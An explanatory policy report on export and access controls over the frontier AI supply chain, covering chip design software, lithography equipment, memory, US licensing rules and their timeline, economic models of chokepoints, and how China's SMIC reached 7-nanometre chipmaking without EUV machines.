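# Restricting the tools or restricting the products: export and access controls as levers over frontier AI

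## The supply chain behind a frontier model and the laws that restrict it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips working together, and those chips come from a long supply chain in which a handful of companies, and at one stage a single company, serve the whole world. Governments have used this concentration by imposing export controls, which require a seller to obtain a government licence before sending a given item, or the knowledge of how to make it, to certain countries or buyers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the United States has tightened export controls since 2018 to slow China's progress in advanced chips and in the AI that runs on them.

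Upstream controls restrict the chipmaking equipment, design software and training software that engineers use to make AI chips or models. Product controls restrict the finished items, chiefly AI chips, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and access to a model. The number of suppliers a government has to deal with differs considerably between these points in the supply chain.

### From design software to a finished chip

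Engineers at a company such as Nvidia describe what a chip should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that description into files that lay out billions of transistors for a factory to print. Three companies dominate this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, part of the German group Siemens. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share above 85 percent.

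The files then go to a chip factory, or fab. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a thin silicon disk, the wafer, passes through hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines, which add and remove material until the circuits are complete. The machines account for 70 to 80 percent of the $10–20 billion that a new fab costs. Many sell for $5–10 million. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns, sells for up to nearly $400 million, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes it. The suppliers of the other machines are mostly in the United States, Europe and Japan.

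Fabs that can make the most advanced chips are nearly as scarce. The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC of Taiwan controls about 90 percent of the world's advanced fabrication. In 2024 and 2025, the four leading American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11 percent of leading-edge wafer capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking gear.

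The memory and packaging links in the supply chain serve AI almost exclusively. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor, and only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply it in volume. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory stacks on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process it calls CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that the processor is made about sixteen weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged about eight weeks before. Packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024, but by the second half of 2025 it was memory. The four American designers were then consuming nearly all the world's HBM, and memory had grown to about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Restricting HBM therefore affects few buyers outside AI, unlike restricting leading-edge wafers.

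The finished chip is usually Nvidia's. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, call Nvidia's data-centre processors by far the most widely used chips for AI work. They find that AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap, but not enough to threaten Nvidia's position. Google and Amazon also design chips.

### From the chip to a paying customer

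The chips go into data centres, where fast links let them work together on one problem. The world's largest operators, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, are all American, but they and their smaller competitors have data centres in many countries, so this stage of the chain is more spread out than the earlier ones.

Engineers write a model in a training framework such as PyTorch, which anyone may download for free and no single seller controls. CUDA, the platform beneath the framework, belongs to Nvidia, the dominant chipmaker, and includes libraries tuned to Nvidia hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues list these libraries among the reasons that AI progress has kept its pace.

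The next step is the training run, in which the developer feeds the model data and the chips repeatedly adjust its weights. Developers measure the computation in arithmetic operations, and the number used for frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Developers do this work for themselves, so there is no supplier in the usual sense. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and several laboratories in China. One of the Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, used the H800, a chip whose links to other chips Nvidia had slowed so that the company could still sell it in China.

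A finished model is a file of weights. A developer can keep the file on its own servers or publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with enough chips can run. Customers who want only the model's answers can pay for access over the internet, without the file or the chips. Others rent chips by the hour and run whatever they like. Ansari gives the usual explanation for why governments have focused on hardware rather than later stages of the supply chain: compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a lot of power; excludable, because sellers can refuse to deliver chips; and quantifiable, because one can count operations. Data, algorithms and copied weights have these properties to a lesser degree. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated, and that the period in which governments can rely on this concentration is shortening.

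### Where upstream ends

Whether an item counts as upstream depends on what a control is meant to deny, so treating the finished chip as the product and everything before it as upstream is a convention. An AI chip is a product of ASML's machines and TSMC's fab, but an input to a model. High-bandwidth memory is a finished good for Samsung and a component for Nvidia. The chain also loops, since lithography machines contain chips and chip designers run their software on chips.

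The distinction between tools and products affects what a buyer can do next. A country that cannot buy AI chips may try to make them, which requires equipment, memory and design software. A country that cannot get the equipment may try to buy chips or rent them abroad. A third option is to design chips at home and have them made abroad. The Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, used other design firms as intermediaries to have its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC. Huawei did not need a lithography machine or Nvidia chips to do this.

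### The legal instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers the Export Administration Regulations. Nearly every control in these regulations works by requiring a licence. The controls differ in what triggers that requirement and in how BIS treats the application.

- A control list entry covers a type of item, which BIS describes by its technical characteristics. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and because Nvidia's H200 falls within it, an exporter needs a licence to send one to China or Macau, as the law firm Fenwick explains.
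- The Entity List covers named organisations and addresses. BIS added China's National University of Defense Technology in 2015; in July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty over design software it had sold to the university between 2015 and 2021, and paid about $213 million in penalties.
- An end-use rule depends on what the buyer will do with an item, even an item that would otherwise need no licence. IAPS gives the case of a machine that an importing firm is likely to use for making advanced chips.
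- The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American licensing to goods made abroad. A Japanese toolmaker that builds a machine with American software or equipment may need a BIS licence to ship it to China.
- A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. If an equipment maker in California shows restricted process technology to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, the law treats it as an export to China.
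- An is-informed letter imposes a licence requirement on one company by direct notice, without a published rule. In May 2025 BIS told the makers of chip design software that they needed licences for sales to China. It lifted the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms.
- A presumption of denial is a policy for reviewing applications: BIS starts from refusal, and the applicant has to overcome it. BIS applied it to H200 sales to China until January 2026.

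The Foreign Direct Product Rule covers only some foreign items made with American technology. As BIS words the version tied to the Entity List, the item must be the direct product of specified kinds of US technology or software, or come from a plant (or a major component of one) that is itself such a product. Because most advanced fabs use American tools, the rule still has a very wide reach. The deemed export rule has wide exceptions. According to BIS's *What is a deemed export?*, it does not apply to permanent residents or to people with protected status such as refugees, and research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish needs no licence.

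Lawyers disagree somewhat about how strict a presumption of denial is. Loveless, in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, writes that most applications were automatically rejected under it, while BIS clarified in October 2023 that the presumption leaves room to consider and approve individual cases. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review, subject to security conditions, but kept the licence requirement (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

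Since 17 November 2023, BIS has also required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. The rule covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, for example. BIS restated the requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

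The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can relax licence requirements as well as impose them. Licence exceptions exempt whole classes of shipment, and since 2007 a validated end-user programme has let BIS approve a recipient in China once, so that exporters need no separate licence for each delivery. Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants had that status until BIS withdrew it, effective 31 December 2025.

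These laws assume that something crosses a border or changes hands, so they fit remote use badly. BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS took the same view of software on an American server, so long as the foreign user could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips in a third country even if nobody could lawfully ship those chips to it. BIS narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The licence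 requirement still depends on the movement of the chip, combined with its end use, so BIS has not had to declare that renting is exporting.

### What other governments add

ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. The United States can apply its export controls to such firms through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, or it can persuade their governments to impose controls under their own laws.

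More than forty states have coordinated export controls on weapons and on goods with both civil and military uses through the Wassenaar Arrangement since 1996. Its controls on chipmaking equipment go back to the Cold War. It decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so new controls against China are hard to agree there. The newer controls have come from bilateral bargaining. The first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block EUV sales to China in 2019, and Japan and the Netherlands have since written their own controls on chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 the United States widened the reach of its Foreign Direct Product Rule and, as an inducement, exempted countries that adopt controls in line with its own, including Japan and the Netherlands, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

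### The rules in order

The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service for the American rules up to 2025, from IAPS for the Dutch decision, and from BIS and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) for the latest entries. The BIS chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 have almost the same title, both beginning *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, so citations need the year to distinguish them.

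| Date | Government | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Blocks sales of EUV lithography machines to China |
| May 2020 | United States | Extends the Foreign Direct Product Rule to chips that foreign firms make for Huawei with US technology, software or equipment |
| October 2022 | United States | Creates control list entries for advanced AI chips and some chipmaking equipment; restricts supercomputer and advanced-chip end uses in China |
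| October 2023 | United States | Catches chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2022 limits; adds the headquarters rule; specifies equipment in more detail |
| December 2024 | United States | Restricts HBM and the equipment for making it; widens the Foreign Direct Product Rule; adds 140 organisations to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | United States | Issues the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model weights |
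| May 2025 | United States | Announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
| January 2026 | United States | Moves H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | United States | Restricts chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely; requires licences for five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil, Thailand); formally removes most of the diffusion rule |

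The diffusion rule was the most ambitious of these, and it never operated as designed. The United States and eighteen close partners needed no licences. Most other countries faced a cap on the total computing power each company could bring in, with easier terms for data centres that BIS had approved in advance. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule also created the first control list entry for model weights, 4E091, which covered unpublished models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

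Industry and partner governments protested, and the Trump administration shelved the rule in May 2025. It remained law, although many accounts, including the Congressional Research Service's, date its end to that month. According to Morrison Foerster, companies spent a year and a half unsure which of its provisions still applied. A new rule of 19 November 2026 removed most of the text, including the entry for model weights, but kept an exception for certain chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for AI chips.

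## Deciding what a control is for and how to judge it

Whether a rule as broad as the diffusion rule works depends on what a government wants from it, and governments often leave that vague. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, the sanctions specialist Fishman (2026) complains that American policymakers rarely set clear objectives when they use economic pressure.

### Four aims

A government may use a control to deny a particular state some capability, to delay that state's progress, to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and other small actors, or to slow AI development everywhere. A control that achieves one of these aims can fail to achieve another.

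Denial is the hardest goal to achieve. CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated technology controls during the Cold War, did not prevent the Soviet Union from getting key technologies, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). But covert buying is usually slower than ordinary trade, so a regime that fails at denial can still delay its target. American policy on China since 2022 has aimed at open-ended delay. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes how Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called for as large a lead as possible, dropping the older "sliding scale" under which the United States tried to stay a certain distance ahead.

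A control that delays a state may do nothing about small actors. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026), a study of when developers should release open-weight models, points out that chip controls may slow the training of later models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. A criminal group can download those weights and needs only enough chips to run them. Conversely, a developer that keeps its weights private and screens its customers can shut out a fraud ring that could never train a model, but not a government that can train its own.

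Slowing AI development everywhere requires different levers. Memory supply limited the output of AI chips in late 2025, so Nvidia could sell elsewhere the chips it could not sell in China, and the total number of chips worldwide hardly changed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only two would cap chip production, and the same two would control exports of chipmaking equipment, while seven would set up a registry of where chips are. A production cap would limit the worldwide total, but it would be a poor way to hold back a rival that refused to sign.

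Fishman adds coercion, in which a government threatens to withhold something to change another government's behaviour. Coercion and delay call for opposite policies. He argues that the United States should let China grow dependent on American technology and hold the threat of a cutoff in reserve if the aim is to deter an invasion of Taiwan, but should cut off the technology now if the aim is to weaken China's forces before a war. Both policies have had advocates in the Trump administration.

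### Seven tests

The same tests apply to any lever, though how much each one matters depends on the aim.

- How few suppliers there are. Fishman counts a market as a chokepoint only if one country, or a group of close allies, holds something near a monopoly. He puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 85 percent. The number of governments matters as well: *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American chip controls rely on the cooperation of the other producer countries.
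- How hard substitution is. In January 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, yet within a year of the outbreak American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. A typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production. Chipmaking equipment is at the difficult end. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* explains China's weaker progress there than in electric cars by the far greater complexity of the machines.
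- How soon the control bites, meaning the time before the target has less than it would otherwise have had.
- How long it lasts. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that control regimes expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages partners to defect. Fishman warns against tightening in small steps, because the target adapts between them.
- How visible evasion is. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, separate three things a government may need to check: where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for. Ansari observes that the chip controls do not in themselves provide the means to check any of this, or to detect diversion through third countries.
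- Whether a mistake can be undone. In June 2026 a US directive restricted access to a running AI service, as *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts. A government can reverse an order of that kind by withdrawing it. Nobody can recall published weights, and a target that has built its own factories will probably keep them.
- Who else is hurt. This includes the sellers, their other customers and allied countries whose firms lose trade. It also includes the victims of retaliation, since, as Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* points out, other powers now have chokepoints of their own. China earned about $3.4 billion from rare-earth exports in 2024. Fishman cites US government researchers who estimate that losing 30 percent of the American supply of just one of these elements, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion.

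Software does badly on several of these tests. The United States once classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the knowledge spread anyway through academic publication and open-source code, and the government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000.

### Where a restricted country's compute comes from

For levers that act on hardware, one sum covers most of the ground. The compute available to a restricted country in a given year is

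surviving stock + legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic output + compute rented abroad.

The usual unit of compute is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated performance. Surviving stock means chips from earlier years that still work. Chips that arrive this year, legally or not, join next year's stock along with domestic output, but rented compute does not. Legal imports include chips designed to fall below the limits. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* reports that, a month after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, Nvidia was shipping a new line of such chips to Chinese customers for testing. The Ascend chips that Huawei obtained from TSMC through intermediaries count as smuggled rather than domestic, even though a Chinese company designed them.

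| Term | Levers that act on it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving stock | None directly, since the chips are already in the country | Years, as chips fail or become obsolete |
| Legal imports | AI chip controls | Almost none |
| Smuggled chips | Enforcement and location checks | Months, depending on inspectors |
| Domestic output | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Months, once stockpiles run out |
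| Domestic output | Controls on design software | Until the next chip design |
| Domestic output | Controls on chipmaking equipment | Years |
| Compute rented abroad | Licences for chips going to foreign data centres | Grows as new data centres open |

Controls on model weights and on access to models are not in the table because they affect none of the five terms. Restricting training frameworks would not change the sum either, although it could reduce the useful work a country gets from its chips.

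The terms also affect one another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists smuggling, uncontrolled chips and cloud access as the short-term ways around a chip ban, and a separate supply chain as the long-term way. A chip ban therefore cuts legal imports but tends to raise the other inflows.

These invented numbers illustrate the timing of the two controls. Suppose a country starts with 100,000 H100-equivalents and loses a fifth of the chips it owns every year. Without controls, it imports 50,000 a year, smuggles none and rents another 10,000. Its own factories make 10,000 in year 1, and their output grows by 10,000 a year. A chip ban at the start of year 1 ends legal imports, but smuggling rises to 10,000 a year and renting to 20,000. An equipment control starting the same day has no effect until year 3, because the factories already have the machines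 for year 2. From then on, domestic output stays at 20,000 a year.

| Invented totals, in thousands of H100-equivalents | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 170 | 208 | 248 | 291 | 335 |
| Equipment control only | 170 | 208 | 238 | 263 | 282 |
| Chip ban only | 140 | 146 | 161 | 183 | 210 |
| Both | 140 | 146 | 151 | 155 | 158 |

The chip ban takes effect in the first year, but it removes only 30,000 because smuggling and renting replace some of the lost imports. By year 5 the country has about as much compute as it would have had in year 2 without the ban, a delay of three years. The equipment control removes about 52,000 in year 5 with or without the chip ban. That is 16 percent of the country's compute if it can still import chips and 25 percent if it cannot. Neither control removes the compute the country had at the start, so a government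 that wants denial has to act before the stock builds up.

### Chokepoint theory

The argument over whether to restrict tools or products is older than AI. In a report on technology exports, the Defense Science Board (1976), which advises the Pentagon, called control of design and manufacturing know-how "absolutely vital" to American technological superiority. Buyers who learn to make a product may no longer need the seller, as they would if they bought only the finished product.

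The modern theory comes from Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019). In their account, firms often find it cheaper or more useful to join a payment system or choose a supplier that many others already use, so global networks settle around a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

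Monitoring and exclusion both require that the hub fall within the jurisdiction of the government or its cooperating partners, and that the government have laws and agencies that can give orders to it. Farrell and Newman give two examples. The United States and its allies could both monitor and exclude others through SWIFT, a Belgian-based cooperative for financial messaging. On the internet, the United States could monitor traffic, but it had no institutions that could oblige its e-commerce companies to cut others out. Oil offers little leverage because there are too many sellers.

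Under these assumptions, whether a stage of the supply chain is a good target for controls depends on how concentrated it is and who has jurisdiction over it, not on whether it makes a tool or a finished good. ASML's EUV machines and Nvidia's chips are good targets, but PyTorch is not. The theory also implies a drawback to banning AI chip sales completely, because the government would lose much of the information about who is buying compute that it gets from licensing some sales.

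Controls on tools must meet a further condition. Dallas (2024), writing for the Wilson Center, argues that American strength in design software and equipment is effective only if the supply chain is linear, with no way around the restricted stage, and the target needs the final product for its strategic ends. Huawei found a way around when it had its chips made at TSMC, and a military that can do its work with older chips may not need advanced ones.

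Farrell and Newman expect leverage to decline with use, because firms and states stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. When the United States moved to exclude the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from its supply chains, the Chinese government appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers altogether.

### When the target invests in substitutes

Economists have tried to work out how much a target will invest in replacing what it might lose. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country that supplies an input to foreign firms and threatens to withdraw it unless they make concessions. Other governments anticipate this and subsidise a domestic alternative or restrict use of the foreign input. The model assumes that the foreign and domestic inputs can substitute for each other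 and that each becomes more productive as more firms use it. In the simplest version, every country decouples completely and ends up worse off than it would have been without coercion and the defences against it. The dominant country does better if it commits in advance to coerce less.

Power in this model rises steeply near monopoly, and Clayton and colleagues stress that controlling 95 percent of an input gives much more power than controlling 85 percent. In the standard production function they use, if a firm loses suppliers that make up a share *s* of its spending on an input, the cost of that input is multiplied by (1 − *s*)<sup>−1/(ε − 1)</sup>, where ε measures how easily the firm can switch between suppliers. With ε set at 3 for illustration, losing 85 percent of supply multiplies the cost by 2.6, and losing 95 percent multiplies it by 4.5. A small home industry therefore gives a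 target a good deal of protection. The model applies to any input, including the chips used to build AI models, so it favours controlling whichever stage has the highest share and the poorest substitutes. However, it is a theory of threats, and fits bargaining better than a ban that a government means to keep.

Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, model the restriction itself. Their firms do more research when their market grows, and trade carries know-how across borders. Leaving out constants and differences between industries, technology in a country grows each year by the sum, over all source countries, of

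(share of purchases from that source)<sup>ν</sup> × (new ideas produced there).

The estimate of ν from patent citations is about 0.3, so a country that buys 10 percent more from a partner cites about 3 percent more of that partner's patents.

In this model, an export restriction leads the target's firms to do more research because they face less foreign competition, but it also reduces the know-how that arrives with imports. In a simplified version with two identical countries and otherwise free trade, a 1 percent export tax raises the target's research by (θ + α)/4 percent but lowers technology in both countries by ξ(1 − α)/4 percent. Here θ is how readily buyers switch suppliers when prices change, α is the controlled industry's share of spending, and ξ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly extra research adds to new ideas. If trade carries no know-how, the target's technology rises instead.

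Ma and colleagues also used the full model and real trade data to simulate the higher cost of exporting American dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, to China. Research in the affected Chinese industries rose, but their technology declined. Real income fell by 0.39 percent in China and 0.06 percent in the United States. These simulated effects cover broad industries, so they provide little evidence about a single machine or chip.

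The model does not compare tools with finished goods, so applying it to them is an extrapolation. A buyer probably learns more about making chips from a chipmaking machine that foreign engineers install and service than from a finished processor, though engineers learn from finished chips too. If so, withholding machines is closer to the model's case in which the target's technology falls, and withholding chips is closer to the case in which it rises.

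There is good evidence that targets of export controls respond with research. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule on dual-use exports to China. Officials drafted the rule to cover 77 product categories and then dropped 18, which made it possible to compare Chinese importers of the controlled products with importers of the dropped ones. Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by about 90 percent, and other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. Research spending at the affected firms rose by 49 percent. Patent applications in the related technologies more than quadrupled among Chinese suppliers of the controlled products. But a patent application is not a working substitute, and the study does not show that Chinese products caught up with the American ones.

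A partial restriction can be worse for the country that imposes it than either no restriction or a comprehensive one. Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024), in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, estimate that partly damaging foreign semiconductor production would lower American real income, while damaging it comprehensively would raise it. The best policy also depends on the aim. Ma and colleagues found that the trade policy that would most increase American income includes subsidies for technology exports to China, because a larger market pays for more research at home. When they added the goal of making China poorer, the best policy became prohibitive export taxes.

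The same kind of response changes the invented figures above. Suppose the chip ban leads the country's own chipmakers to produce 50% more from year 3 onwards. The country's total in year 5 is then 261,000 instead of 210,000, which recovers about two-fifths of the loss caused by the ban. If an equipment control is also in force, the chipmakers have the same incentive to expand but cannot buy the machines, and the total stays at 158,000 as long as domestic toolmakers cannot supply them.

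## Restricting lithography and other chipmaking equipment

The invented figures above are based on the assumption that an equipment control would stop a country's chip output from growing after two years. The real controls on China have had a weaker effect. ASML has exported no EUV machines to China since the Dutch ban of 2019 (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026, *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*). Yet SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has since brought out three versions of a 7-nanometre process on older machines. Labels such as "7 nanometres" name a generation of manufacturing and do not match any one measurement on the chip.

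### How a scanner prints a pattern

A fab builds a chip in layers, repeating a cycle of steps for each one (Fuller 2023). One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine, or scanner, then projects the layer's pattern onto the resist from a master copy called a mask. Developer fluid washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the film that the resist no longer covers. Other machines clean the wafer, measure the features and look for defects.

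An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second. The light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Almost all materials, including glass, absorb light at this wavelength, so the machine steers it with mirrors. An immersion DUV scanner uses 193-nanometre light and lenses, with a layer of purified water between the last lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

The wavelength sets a limit on the pitch, the distance from one printed line to the next:

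smallest pitch = 2 × k<sub>1</sub> × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and is 1.35 for immersion scanners and 0.33 for standard EUV ones. k<sub>1</sub> reflects how well the fab handles the rest of the printing process, and cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure. With k<sub>1</sub> at 0.28, an immersion scanner can print lines at a pitch of 80 nanometres, and an EUV scanner can in principle print them at 23. The finest wiring on a 7-nanometre-class chip has a pitch of about 40 nanometres, so an immersion scanner cannot print it in one exposure.

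### Multi-patterning and its price

One way round the limit is to split a layer's pattern between two masks. The fab exposes and etches half of the lines, then exposes and etches the other half in the gaps. Another way, which fabs use for the tightest layers, needs fewer fine exposures but more work from other machines. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open a recent Huawei phone chip and inferred that SMIC makes its transistors' fins, the thin ridges that carry the current, in this way:

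1. A scanner prints temporary lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. A deposition machine coats them evenly, on top and on both sides.
3. An etching machine strips the coating from the flat surfaces, which leaves a thin wall on each side of every line.
4. The fab removes the original lines. Two walls now stand where there was one line, so the pitch is 64 nanometres.
5. The fab repeats steps 2 to 4 with the walls as the new lines, which gives a pitch of 32 nanometres.

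Extra exposures then cut the walls wherever the design needs a gap. One round of this process is double patterning, and two rounds are quadruple patterning. In the chip that Ahmad and Wagner examined, the finest wiring layer, with a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, needed quadruple patterning, and the next two needed double patterning. On TSMC's comparable N6 process, double patterning is enough throughout.

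The extra steps needed without EUV machines take machine time. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, which has EUV machines for the critical layers. The extra steps also use deposition and etching capacity, so controls on scanners are stronger when combined with controls on deposition and etching machines.

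Multi-patterning also lowers yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, because each exposure must align with the last to within a few nanometres and each extra step can introduce defects. Defects fall more or less at random, so in the simplest model yield is e<sup>−DA</sup>, where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. Large AI chips are therefore affected most. A process that yields 20 percent on a die (the bare piece of silicon) of 665 square millimetres would yield about 38 percent on one of 400, producing about twice as much working silicon per wafer. Epoch AI reports that Huawei made this reduction in die size between its Ascend 910C and Ascend 950, and gives yield at SMIC as the likely reason.

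### How SMIC reached 7 nanometres

SMIC had most of the machines it needed before the United States restricted them. It was selling 14-nanometre chips in 2019, and according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, sometimes more than 90 percent of the equipment for that generation can also make chips at 10 nanometres and below. TSMC had mass-produced 7-nanometre chips without EUV by 2018. SMIC lacked practice at 7 nanometres, so it started with cryptocurrency-mining chips, which are simpler than phone processors because they lack dense memory. It was selling them by July 2022.

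Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, released in August 2023, used a chip made with N+2, SMIC's second version of the process. Ten months earlier, the United States had tried to push Chinese chipmaking back to nodes older than 14 nanometres. SMIC had been developing N+2 since early 2020. Industry sources told CSIS that foreign advisers had helped, but none of these advisers could be American after October 2022.

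The third version, N+3, is the most advanced in China. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in the Kirin 9030, the processor of Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights found it significantly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung, despite months of speculation that the chip might be a 5-nanometre one. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 108 million for TSMC's N6, which makes N+3 roughly a 6-nanometre process by the industry's usual labels. Its finest wiring is more closely spaced than that on Intel's new 18A chips, but its overall density is 38 percent below the densest version of 18A.

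SMIC's next step, to 5 nanometres, is harder. When CSIS published its paper in 2023, no major chipmaker had mass-produced such chips without EUV. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC would have to shrink the spacing of the transistor gates from 57 to 54 nanometres, fit fewer wiring tracks into each cell and move one or two more wiring layers to quadruple patterning to match TSMC's N5, which TSMC introduced in 2020. They consider each change plausible, but expect the combination to take longer and cost more than the last step did.

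### Four ways to draw the line

Existing equipment controls depend on the machine's performance, the generation of chip the buyer says it will make, the buyer's name and the destination country, often in combination.

| The control depends on | What the exporter must establish | How Chinese buyers got round it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine performance | The machine's specifications | Bought machines just under the limit and upgraded them |
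| Declared chip generation | What the fab will make | Ordered for older fabs, then moved machines or wafers |
| Named company | Who the buyer is | Bought through unlisted affiliates |
| Whole country | Where the machine is going | No known case for complete EUV machines |

A machine's wavelength, aperture and overlay (how accurately it lines up one exposure with the last) are measurable, so exporters can apply limits on them without guessing at anyone's intentions. It is harder to decide where to set those limits. Fuller reports that the original American limits for immersion scanners, from October 2022, matched no machine then on sale. A year later the United States extended them to ASML's NXT:1980Di, which Pan and Cao, in *How the latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link*, group among the less advanced systems. Buyers can also improve a machine after delivery. Tom's Hardware,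 citing the Financial Times, reports in *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* that Chinese fabs have bought better wafer stages, optics and sensors through secondary channels and hired independent engineers to fit them. Since December 2024 BIS has restricted software that would adapt scanners to multi-patterning.

**Declared chip generation.** The American rule of October 2022 bars a sale if the exporter knows that the equipment will make logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, or memory chips past set limits. The rule allows sales for ordinary chipmaking, but the exporter has to rely largely on the buyer's word about how the equipment will be used. The NXT:1980i, another ASML immersion scanner, can make both 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips. Ball (2025) testified to the House of Representatives that the Dutch government lets certain Chinese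 firms buy this scanner for mature chips, and that the machines then go into stockpiles or onto more advanced lines. SMIC could not get licences for its advanced Shanghai fab, so, according to Fuller, it ordered equipment in the name of its older fabs, even when only the Shanghai fab could plausibly have used it.

A chipmaker can also get around equipment controls by moving wafers between a restricted building and an unrestricted one. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, describe two SMIC buildings joined by an automated overhead track. One was on the US Entity List, while the other could import equipment because it officially made only older chips. The definition of a chip generation is also open to dispute. A process at CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, fell under the 2022 limit of 18 nanometres, but a new calculation method in the 2023 rules put it above the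 limit, and CXMT relabelled it from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19.

The extent of diversion is disputed. One of CSIS's industry sources called illegal diversion of parts and materials to advanced fabs "rampant" after October 2022. Others said that stories of whole machines being diverted were entirely false and that third parties, not American firms, had diverted the parts.

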